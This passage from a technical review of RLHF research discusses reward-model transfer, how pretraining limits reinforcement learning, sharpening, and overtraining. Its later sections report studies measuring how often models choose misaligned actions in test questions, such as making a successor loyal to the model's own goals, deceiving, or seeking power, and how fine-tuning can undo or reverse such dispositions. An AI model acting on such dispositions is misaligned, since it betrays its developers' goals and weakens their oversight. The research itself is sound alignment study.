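When only the language changed, DIAL performed as well as training on labels from the new language. The test was favourable, though, because the Korean, Thai and Chinese posts were machine-translated from English. When the transfer was from fragments to whole essays, DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap to training on essay labels, and a simpler method ranked the essays slightly more accurately.

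Making two domains look alike can also match the wrong features. Suppose a model has to pick the odd one out, which is always a vegetable among fruits in training but always a fruit among vegetables in the new domain. The model can satisfy both of DIAL's goals by learning to avoid fruit, and then get every new example wrong. Wu and Choudhury recommend using more varied text from the new domain to make such shortcuts harder to learn.

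Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trains a reward model on comparisons from several domains. An inner step fine-tunes a policy using the current reward model. An outer step then adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy gives more probability to the answers people preferred. Jia reports better results than several other methods on 22 domains held out of training. The method needs no comparisons from a new domain, but it needs example answers.

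### What predicts transfer

Transfer depends most on whether the two domains share criteria of quality. If they don't, a reward model that applies its old rule faithfully in the new domain does harm, as with helpfulness and harmlessness, and neither a better representation nor a closer match between the domains can correct this. Summaries and their translations share most criteria, which helps explain why reward models transferred so easily between languages. Wu and colleagues expect less transfer on tasks that depend on culture. A developer can check for a reversed rule by measuring the reward model's accuracy on 200 judged pairs from the new domain. The standard error is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to reveal a reversal but too large to choose between two decent reward models.

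Surface style is the next factor, though the evidence for it is less clear. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3, 275 in UltraFeedback and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Compared with models trained on the dataset being tested, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 was 3.8 points less accurate on UltraFeedback and 11.7 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful. The datasets also differ in their prompts and judges (GPT-4 for UltraFeedback), so length alone cannot explain the difference. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in policies fine-tuned on translated summaries. These did much worse than policies fine-tuned on original summaries, but the gap narrowed when the examples in every language came from the same collection of how-to articles.

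The base model must already represent both domains, because a reward model can transfer a preference between them only if it represents equivalent answers similarly. Beyond that, more exposure does not seem to matter much. In the six-language study, neither a language's share of the pretraining text nor its grammatical similarity to the target predicted which reward models would transfer. However, all six languages were fairly well represented, as were the three in the DIAL experiments, so these results offer little guidance for languages with very little text online, where comparisons are also hardest to collect.

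## How pretraining scale and data set the limits of the loop

Selection can keep only answers that the policy sometimes writes, so the base model limits the loop however good the judges are. Suppose a round samples four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, 80,000 in all. If one answer in 1,000 shows some useful habit, such as asking the user for a missing detail, selection has about 80 examples to work with, and the next round will have more. If only one answer in a million shows it, there is a 92% chance that the round contains no examples. Repeated rounds can make a rare answer more common only after it has been sampled. Developers can add such answers from outside the loop, as Meta did when its annotators edited Llama 3's answers, but the skill then comes from people rather than the model.

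### How next-token training produces coverage

Coverage, the probability that a model already gives to good answers, comes mostly from pretraining, although nobody trains for it directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why it appears anyway. They measure it as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

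where $\hat\pi$ is the pretrained model and $\pi$ is a source of the answers the developer wants. This is the share of $\pi$'s answers that the model writes at most $1/N$ times as often as $\pi$ does, so a low value means good coverage. An answer that is $N$ times rarer takes about $N$ times as many samples to find. For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, Chen and colleagues proved that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

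Next-token training lowers this value because its loss is logarithmic. Suppose a candidate model gives 5% of texts less than a hundredth of their true probability. Each of those texts in the training set raises its loss by at least log 100, or 4.6 nats, relative to a model with the true probabilities. The candidate can't offset this on the other 95% of texts, because probabilities must add up to 1 and it can raise theirs only slightly. With enough text, training therefore rules the candidate out. Larger gaps raise the loss more, so training needs less text to rule out models that have them, which is why Chen and colleagues find that coverage improves faster for larger values of $N$.

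Coverage can be good even when the average error is huge. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has some rare property and the model trains on 500 answers. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 has the property, in which case the model learns to give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is then infinite, but coverage fails on only 0.1% of answers. The divergence also grows with the length of a text, because small errors on each token add up. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about graphs, the final divergence rose in proportion to the length of the answers, while coverage stayed about the same.

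These results concern coverage of the pretraining text, which must contain good answers to the later task. If right answers make up only a tenth of the relevant text, the model needs about ten times as many samples to find one. The proofs also assume that the network can match the text exactly, which no real model does.

### When pretraining loss misleads

Developers usually judge a base model by its pretraining loss, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that depends on the text. The divergence is an average, so it can be low even when coverage, which depends on the worst-represented answers, is poor. For example, if model A gives every answer half its true probability and puts the rest on nonsense, its divergence is 0.69 nats. If model B is almost perfect on 95% of answers but gives the other 5% a thousandth of their true probability, its divergence is only 0.30 nats,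 so it has the better loss. But if a later task needs an answer from that 5%, 100 samples will include one 92% of the time with A and 0.5% of the time with B.

Similarly, in the graph task, divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Chen and colleagues found a better starting point for best-of-N sampling by running a tournament between saved versions of the model than by taking the version with the lowest divergence. Training settings can also affect a model's usefulness in ways that loss doesn't show. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training. Stronger decay in pretraining gave better results after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, so choosing the setting by pretraining loss alone can lead to the wrong base model.

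Nobody can compute coverage for real text, because its true probabilities are unknown. The practical substitute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

### How little pretraining is enough

Two studies from 2026 measured how pretraining affects later training. Both used verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of the answer, so neither tested human preferences.

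Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved versions along the way. They then applied GRPO directly to the saved versions, without SFT. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Under the widely used Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would train on about 20 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, GRPO alone, which does not train on worked solutions, matched SFT followed by GRPO.

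The 18% comes from runs that went well. With a worse random seed at the same stage, single-answer accuracy barely rose and pass@32 fell, even though the training reward looked almost identical. On validation problems, that run earned only the small bonus for correct formatting. The problem had disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GRPO alone did worse than SFT followed by GRPO. The team tried to improve this in two ways. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text raised accuracy both before and after GRPO, but the gain from GRPO was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining made the gain much larger. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model took four times as much compute as the original, while adding the extra text took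 only 20% more.

The extra text, however, included more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems. The result therefore shows that text close to the target task is valuable, but not that more text in general is better than a larger model. A developer can supply task-specific text only after deciding what the task is.

Sampling more answers during training did not make up for a weak base model. In a separate test, GRPO with 64 answers per prompt ended at about the same accuracy as GRPO with five. The base model's pass@k did predict the outcome, rising together with the trained model's pass@k across checkpoints and, on MATH, across all three pretraining set-ups. This is partly expected, since a model that starts higher tends to finish higher. But measuring pass@k requires only sampling and checking answers, so it can be done with little compute before a test that needs much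 more.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a fully controlled setting. Reasoning carried over to a rare context only if pretraining had included at least a little text about that context. With the same training budget, adding a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) similarly show that reinforcement learning in a simplified network works best with many examples that are not too hard for the pretrained model. Their theory treats reinforcement learning as regression on the final answer, without sampling, so it does not include the explanation given here for the limit.

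### A scaling law from chess

Varying both pretraining and post-training is too expensive with large language models, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible moves. Finally, they ran GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model played every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They did this for models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, with many different amounts of pretraining.

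Accuracy on puzzles of medium difficulty followed

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives the accuracy at a reference amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the accuracy gained from each tenfold increase in $C$.

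Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the models' final accuracy almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in absolute value at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the largest. The accuracy gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the logarithm of the pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84), and model size added little. Models with more pretraining thus improved faster and finished with higher accuracy. The gain per tenfold increase can stay constant only in the middle of the learning curve, because accuracy cannot pass 100%, and gains did shrink on easy puzzles as the stronger models approached that ceiling.

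Loss was a good guide here but a poor one in the examples above, probably because Shen and colleagues trained all their models on the same kind of text with the same recipe. Under those conditions, a lower loss usually came with better coverage. The link is weaker between models with different settings or training text.

Shen and colleagues also estimated how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With little compute, more pretraining helps more than extra reinforcement learning, but the returns to pretraining diminish. When the team used the fitted formula to choose the model size as well, the best share rose from about 20% at the budget suited to a 50-million-parameter model to 28% at the budget suited to a 680-million-parameter model.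 These shares are predictions from the formula, though its predicted best accuracies closely match the measured ones.

As a partial check outside chess, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Both patterns appeared again after SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They used only one model size, so they could not measure the effect of size, and they did not test how best to divide the compute.

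### What is known for human preferences

No comparable sweep seems to exist for human comparisons. The basic limit should be the same, because preference training also learns from sampled answers. But at the start of training, a learned reward model can help a weak policy move from bad answers to less bad ones, because it ranks answers even when all of them are wrong. GRPO with an automatic check learns nothing from such a set. The low-compute forecast is harder to make with human comparisons, though, because they don't establish which answers are good enough to count towards pass@k.

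*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses the coverage of the preference dataset, not of the pretraining text, to analyse how online RLHF differs from methods such as DPO that learn from a fixed dataset.

The best-known evidence on model size comes from Bai and colleagues, who gave models of up to 52 billion parameters the same RLHF training and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score of the small models but raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models, which did worse only on trivia questions. When the prompt contained examples, RLHF left the large models' scores about the same, which suggests that it mostly made existing knowledge easier to use without examples. RLHF also improved the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the benefit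 grew with size.

Two details of the project may exaggerate the contrast between large and small models. The crowdworkers had judged answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so their feedback suited large models better than small ones. The team also listed the answer options in its multiple-choice questions, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones.

The largest models do not always gain the most either. In tests by Hou and colleagues, a 200-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 9-billion-parameter one. Both results could be true, because a very small model may lose general abilities when it is trained to score well with judges, while a very large one has less room to improve, but no single experiment covers the whole range of model sizes.

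### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, using the same kind of supervised training on Anthropic's conversation data for each. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion version before fine-tuning, but afterward it was worse by up to 3% on AlpacaEval and about 2% on several other benchmarks, and had dropped to the level of a model with half as much pretraining.

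Longer pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning, and one explanation is that it makes the network more fragile. In experiments that added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more performance. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it too did more damage to models with more pretraining. As pretraining continues, the base model at first improves faster than this damage grows, but past some point the damage grows faster. A lower learning rate, which makes the changes at each step smaller, delays that point but can leave the model worse at the new task.

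OLMo-1B showed the effect beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens (2,500 per parameter), while models with 7 billion parameters did not show it at up to 3 trillion (about 430 per parameter). If the ratio of tokens to parameters determines when the effect appears, which nobody has established, a 7-billion-parameter model would show it at around 17 trillion tokens. That amount is realistic, since Meta pretrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. It may be less susceptible to the effect, because Bansal and colleagues found that SFT lowered their model's scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while GRPO left them almost unchanged.

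Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to this step, after which small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. They also fine-tuned four models of 1 billion parameters at several learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. Models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability. The pretraining schedule may not be the whole cause. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every pretraining run of their small models, yet the models trained for longer were more fragile, although they also spent more steps at low rates.

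Shen and colleagues saw no such reversal in chess. Within each model size, more pretraining always led to better results after SFT. However, fine-tuning on chess puzzles is similar to pretraining on chess games, so there was less to forget.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recommends overtraining to developers who will draw many samples per prompt. Sampling from a smaller model takes less compute, so when sampling is included in the compute budget, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. This result held on eight tasks and after post-training. The advice suits the loop because every round draws many samples, but a developer who follows it should test the fine-tuned model as well as the base model.

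### Whether training sharpens old abilities or adds new ones

If the base model sets the limit, reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities the model already has. Researchers call this sharpening and test for it by raising k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96% for the base model and only 50% for the trained one.

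In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The trained models led at small k, but the original models caught up at tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

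Lucky guesses do not explain the result. The team read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one valid chain. Loss of variety does not fully explain the result either, since sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature narrowed the gap but did not close it.

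Bansal and colleagues instead attribute sharpening to the SFT stage, in which the model sees solutions to the same questions before GRPO begins. When they applied GRPO directly to their base models, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When they ran SFT first, GRPO raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. This can't be the general explanation, because Yue and colleagues ran their mathematics tests on base models without SFT and still saw sharpening. Bansal and colleagues used base models with far less pretraining, which therefore had more left to learn. They also tested only up to 32 samples, and the pass@k curves for the models before and after GRPO may cross at a higher number.

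On easy chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These two effects partly cancel, which explains why pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

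Whether making a rare move more likely counts as adding a new ability depends partly on the definition. A move with a probability of 4% will almost certainly turn up in 128 samples, so the model could already find it. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model has only about a 1 in 16,000 chance per sample of solving it. Training that makes each move common lets the model find a solution it would almost never have written before.

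This may be why the clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks with many steps. *KARL* (2026) reports on an agent for knowledge tasks, built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air and trained in three iterations. Its best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in sixteen. *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, reports ordinary sharpening in Qwen3-14B, with pass@1 up by 2.1 points and pass@64 down from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence alone, since on a 30-problem test it would mean solving 19 problems instead of 20.

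The table sets the results side by side.

| Experiment | Training started from | Largest k | Result at the largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | Released base models | 128 to 1,024 | Base model ahead |
| Bansal and colleagues, no SFT | Partly pretrained base models | 32 | Trained model ahead |
| Bansal and colleagues, after SFT | SFT models | 32 | Slightly below the SFT model |
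| Shen and colleagues, chess | SFT models | 16 | Higher in the smallest model, nearly flat in larger ones |
| *KARL* | GLM 4.5 Air | 16 | Trained model ahead |
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B | 64 | Trained model behind |

The trained model is clearly ahead only in tests that stopped at 32 samples or fewer, so none of these results directly refutes Yue and colleagues. But they show that the outcome varies with the starting model and the task, and that reinforcement learning does not always lead to sharpening.

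Part of the disagreement comes from the word "sharpening". Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, use it for training that makes a model's likely answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. In mathematics, with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, this training gave limited gains, while adding a reward for correct answers gave robust gains. The reward clearly matters, but it could still work by selecting correct answers that the base model already wrote, which is what Yue and colleagues mean by sharpening.

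A fall in pass@k is a problem for repeated rounds because the trained policy has to generate the next round's candidates. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes KAPPO, a method in which the developer sets k to control how far training sharpens the model. It also warns that a gain at large k does not prove that the model has found strategies outside the base model's range.

A loop can also exceed its base model's limits by learning from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by its much larger R1. The fine-tuned model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they measured.

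## How pretraining text shapes the values the loop starts from

Pretraining gives a base model dispositions as well as abilities. To predict text, a model has to learn how the people, companies and machines described in it tend to behave. If a prompt then describes the model as an AI assistant, the most likely continuation depends partly on what people have written about AI. Preference training starts from these dispositions. The content of the pretraining text matters little if preference training overwrites them, but if it only adjusts them, some will survive in the finished model. A developer who restarts the policy every round, as Anthropic and Meta did, will then bring them back each time.

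### Four models that differ only in text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The baseline used this text unchanged. For another model, the team used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. The last two used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

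The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers wanted. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503, based on textbooks, had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect extends to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, in per cent.

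| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned examples | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned examples | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. The misaligned examples had little effect, and none on the held-out questions. The team presented the options in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would score 50%. The baseline's 45% is therefore closer to indifference than to a settled preference for misbehaviour, while 9% is a clear preference for the aligned action.

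All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. Given a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model with aligned examples, so the difference from pretraining survived. However, the fine-tuning data was a poor match for the test. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the test questions, like the synthetic documents, covered deception and power-seeking. The team also ran DPO only once, on a fixed set of pairs, so the experiment does not show what several rounds of fresh comparisons would have done.

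Most of the benefit came from the last tenth of base training. After SFT and DPO, a model that trained on the aligned documents only in a short extra stage at the end chose the misaligned action just two percentage points more often than a model that trained on them throughout, which used about ten times as many synthetic tokens. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model. The models with aligned examples did slightly worse on general ability, scoring 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests.

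Two-option questions are a limited test of disposition because they show which action a model picks when both are spelled out, but not whether it would think of the harmful one on its own or carry it out over a long task. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for more realistic tests. They also trained each model only once, and the held-out questions had the same author and format as the others.

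### Why bad examples can help later

After SFT and DPO, the model that saw misaligned examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered baseline, with or without the system prompt, but it still did worse than the model that saw aligned examples. Simple imitation of the AI behavior in the training text does not explain why it did better than the baseline. Timing also mattered, because some models that trained on the misaligned documents only near the end remained more misaligned after fine-tuning.

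Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this for toxic language. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. With 10% forum text, the base model's toxicity, scored from 0 to 100 by an automatic classifier, rose from 41.4 to 49.5. The table shows toxicity after fine-tuning.

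| Share of forum text | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

DPO barely reduced toxicity in the model pretrained on clean text, but greatly reduced it in the more toxic base models. Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of them must overlap. If toxic text is rare in pretraining, toxicity may overlap heavily with unrelated concepts, and training against it disturbs those too. More examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxic text from the model's internal state more accurately when pretraining had included forum posts, though the average improvement was only about one percentage point.

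SFT gained far less from the forum text than DPO did. This may be because DPO directly lowers the probability of rejected answers, which should work better when the network can distinguish their flaws. The benefit also has a limit, since toxicity began to rise again at 20%. Toxicity is largely a matter of wording, so the result may not extend to choices such as whether to deceive a developer. Still, it may help explain why Tice and colleagues got more from adding good examples than from removing text, since many of their aligned documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it.

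### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions throughout fine-tuning. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. SFT changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its share of neutral answers by 38 points. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points instead.

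Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed these positions much less. SimPO still raised support on climate change by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues go too far in calling the changes minimal. They attribute the smaller changes to the datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same position and differ in style or length. When they deliberately built pairs with opposite positions, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. DPO moved the model only part of the way when the chosen answers took the position that the model rarely took. PPO barely changed the model's positions, probably because of its KL penalty.

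The loop described here may have the same weakness. When both answers come from the current policy, they will often reflect the same values, so the judge cannot choose between different ones. The model's tone can then improve every round while an opinion inherited from pretraining stays the same.

Later training can also undo fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity". They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed. The effect increased with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining a small model had received.

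Their theory treats training as compressing several datasets into one model. When further training disturbs the model, the changes roughly follow

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how much the KL divergence between the model and that dataset changes. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model moves 10,000 times further from the fine-tuning data. The spring in the name comes from this equation, which has the same form as the law for two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less.

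The theory is more useful for intuition than for prediction. It assumes that the model learns all the data together, so the order of the data shouldn't matter, but Tice and colleagues found that late documents had an unusually large effect. The experiment is also hard to interpret because the bad examples teach bad behaviour directly, so a decline after training on them is not necessarily a return to what the model learned in pretraining.

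*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual training examples. It attributes most of the reversion to examples with large gradients, where the target text differs greatly from what the fine-tuned model would have written. If that is right, a policy trained on its own selected answers should revert less than one trained to imitate another model's answers.

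A small amount of fine-tuning data can override a disposition learned from documents if the data addresses that disposition directly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13%. In ordinary chat, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

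The content of the fine-tuning data probably explains why this seems to contradict the idea that models resist fine-tuning. Examples unrelated to a disposition leave it in place, however many there are, while a few that clearly conflict with it can reverse it. An invented charter may also be easier to override than attitudes that appear throughout trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

Results from AI companies are also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to the work of Tice and colleagues, found that the effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason, according to a summary by Baines and colleagues. It found no clear improvement in more realistic tests of chat and agents. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* with documents about the principles Claude should follow. These improved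 behaviour in new agentic tests, and the gains could survive reinforcement learning. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents before fine-tuning it on 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The documents reduced harmful actions at every size of fine-tuning dataset.

### Using preferences during pretraining

Developers can also apply preferences from the start of pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, training models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. An automatic scorer, used in place of human judges, rated each sentence on qualities such as toxicity. In the most successful method, the team put a tag before each sentence to mark it as good or bad, then trained the model on all the text as usual. They prompted the finished model with the "good" tag to get good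 text.

This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and largely preserved general abilities in the language tests. Removing the bad text also lowered toxicity, but it reduced ability more on two of three tasks. As in the experiment with forum posts, a model seems to benefit from seeing bad text if it can also learn to recognise it.

Starting early worked better than correcting the model afterwards. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, models scored 0.0013 with tagging throughout training, 0.0018 with tagging in only the last half, and 0.0023 with tagging in only the last tenth. Tice and colleagues found a much smaller penalty for starting late. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. Korbak and colleagues measured what models wrote freely, which is a more demanding test than the choice between two options that Tice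 and colleagues used. They also tagged only ordinary text, whereas Tice and colleagues added documents written about the situations in the test.

### Values that reward models inherit

The reward model, which is supposed to correct the policy's dispositions, also starts from a pretrained network. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models by having them score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success".

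The same difference appears in the base models. For a word with probability $p$ under Gemma and $q$ under Llama, the team calculated

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The logarithms give the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, by the same reasoning that gives a DPO-trained policy its implied reward. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the score. If Gemma gave "freedom" a probability of 0.2 and Llama gave it 0.6, the score would be 0.4 × log 3, or 0.44. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

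To test whether training on comparisons removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 comparisons closed it, but did not close the gap between a reward model built on Qwen and either of the others. Meta used far more comparisons for Llama 2, 1.4 million, but the study covered only one dimension of values, and nobody knows how many comparisons would correct all of them. The study also relied mostly on one-word answers and did not train policies, so it cannot show how much the bias would affect ordinary replies.

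*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that performance, too, varied widely when only the base model changed and the small training dataset stayed the same. Malik and colleagues found another inherited bias, in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they had trained on. This does little harm when all the answers come from one policy, since they get a similar bonus. A bias towards certain values is more serious because it can change which of the policy's answers ranks highest.

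The bias is also hard to notice when the policy and the reward model share a base, as they often do. The policy tends to produce answers that reflect the base model's values, the reward model tends to score them highly, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the base. Training with a reward model from another family could make the policy worse, as Malik and colleagues found in their PPO tests. It is safer to use such a model as a check, by sending human judges the pairs of answers that reward models from two families rank differently.
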